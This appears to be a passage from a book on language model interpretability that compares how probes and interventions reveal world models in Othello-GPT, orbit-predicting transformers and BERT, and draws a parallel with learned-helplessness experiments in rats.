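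Another of their tests checks whether a network distinguishes different situations, and it may be too strict for the networks trained on short routes. It counted a turn as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A network with a perfect map might give a legal but roundabout turn less than that because such turns were rare in training. This objection applies less to the same-place test, since a preference for short routes should favour the same turns whichever way the taxi arrived. It also applies less to the detour test, which accepted any valid route, including a long one.

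The same methods separated the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games passed, and played almost perfectly after the researchers forced unusual moves on it. When two openings led to the same board, the championship version usually treated them differently, and it failed as soon as the forced moves began. Earlier probes had also been less accurate on this version, getting about six squares wrong per board.

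*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that the training data explain much of this. Random games cover far more kinds of position than expert games do, so a network can predict them well only if it learns more of the game's structure. In the book's terms, a network has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can read the state of the world from it, and in the strong sense if that model is also coherent, affects the network's behaviour and works in new situations. The random-game version of Othello-GPT comes close to the strong sense, but broad data do not guarantee a model of that kind. The taxi network trained on random walks coped well with detours but scored only 0.50 on the same-place test.

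### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to test how it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a few examples of such a task and examining how they generalised. A network that has learned how planets move under gravity, for example, should easily learn to calculate the force on a planet.

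They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law this is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One contained only cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the right law, so the search method was not at fault.

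The researchers also returned to Othello, where two different positions can have the same legal moves. Networks trained further to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. In other new tasks, the networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. A transformer that learned those tasks from scratch distinguished different boards better than the one already trained on Othello, scoring 0.84 against 0.62.

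The two methods measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier interventions. Li and colleagues changed the board representation that the network used for its original task. Vafa and colleagues measured which features most readily carried over to a new task. The board representation may guide the middle layers, while further training may build mostly on activity in later layers, which is more closely related to legal moves. The probe errors fit this explanation, rising from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth. Reading and changing the board representation before and after the further training would test the explanation directly.

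Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the earlier network's failure to learn the law of gravity partly to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86 for each coordinate. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that cannot recover distances accurately is unlikely to learn its law.

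In small experiments, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. They also added noise during training so that small errors would not build up as the network predicted one position after another.

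How much of the past the network could use then determined what it learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δt

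next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun.

The new task, a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed mass, was easier than the original. Still, the results show that the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general, and that accurate predictions do not reveal which method a network uses. The network that continues ellipses also has an internal representation, but of the orbit's shape rather than the force behind it.

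### When a heuristic uses a representation

"Representation or heuristic?" can therefore be a misleading choice. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, such as the owner of a square in Othello:

1. The state carries information about it.
2. The system is able to use that information.
3. Using the information enables relevant behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
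4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

The first condition uses a standard measure called mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a disc is equally likely to belong to either player, so the uncertainty about its owner is 1 bit. If the network's activity identifies the owner correctly 99% of the time, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activity carries about 0.92 bits of information about the owner.

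A probe tests the first condition. A simple enough probe also gives some evidence for the second, because if a simple classifier can read the information, the rest of the network probably can too. Interventions test the third and fourth conditions. Othello-GPT meets all four, at least for the positions that researchers have tried.

The third condition shows why a representation can explain behaviour better than a list of rules. Suppose a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and around different obstacles. A separate chain of movements could explain each trip, but a representation of the feeder's location explains them all and also predicts what the squirrel will do from a new starting point.

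However, Yetman does not think flexible behaviour is enough to establish a representation. A driver who reaches a new destination may have used a map or just tried every road.

A heuristic can also depend on a representation. The language model BERT learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether both contained the same words. By this rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule often worked on common tests but failed on sentences designed to expose it. BERT still had to detect the shared words to use the rule, so it may well have represented them.

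Whether the third condition holds in BERT's case depends on what someone wants to explain. Yetman accepts that the rule supports reliable success on the common tests, where it can explain BERT's scores. If the question is whether BERT understands what sentences imply, its failures on the other sentences matter much more. BERT represented which words two sentences shared and used this as a surface heuristic for whether one followed from the other. The small rules in Othello-GPT are similar, since they combine representations of which squares are occupied to determine which player owns them.

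If an intervention changes a state but not the result, the state may still have played a part, because a second process could have produced the same result. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment. Preventing only one would not save it. An intervention may also change more than intended if the same activity carries information about several things, so researchers should use other probes to check what else changed.

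### Learned helplessness

Animal researchers also had a case where two explanations predicted the same behaviour. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks they could not control. When the dogs could later have escaped new shocks, they failed to. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* recounts, researchers explained this for decades as *learned helplessness*, meaning that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference and stopped trying.

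The opposite explanation fits equally well. Passivity may be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and an animal that can end the shocks may learn to suppress it. The escaping animal, rather than the helpless one, would then be the one that has learned something. Both explanations predict that only animals without control will become passive, so repeating the shock experiments could not show which is right.

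The two accounts differ over what protects an animal that has control. If passivity is the default, such an animal needs a brain process to suppress it, and that process runs through the ventral medial prefrontal cortex. José Amat and colleagues silenced this region in rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel, then tested them on a new escape task the next day.

| Account | Rat had control, region active | Rat had control, region silenced |
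|---|---|---|
| Passivity is learned | Escapes later | Escapes later |
| Passivity is the default | Escapes later | Becomes passive |

The rats with the silenced region became as passive as rats that had never had control. They had still learned to turn the wheel, so the silencing had not simply stopped them from learning. Maier and Seligman concluded from this and later work that their original explanation was backwards.

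Researchers can sometimes separate two accounts without intervening in the brain. Outcome devaluation distinguished a habit from a representation of food by behaviour alone, because the two accounts predicted different amounts of lever pressing. The accounts of helplessness differed over an internal process, and Amat and colleagues separated them by choosing an intervention for which the accounts predicted different behaviour.

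Silencing a brain region is a much blunter change than altering Othello-GPT's representation of one square. When Amat and colleagues did it, they showed that rats need the region for control to protect them, but not what the region represents or how it suppresses passivity. With Othello-GPT, researchers could predict which moves should become legal when one disc changed owner. They could also run the same network on the same game with and without the change, whereas Amat and colleagues had to compare different rats.
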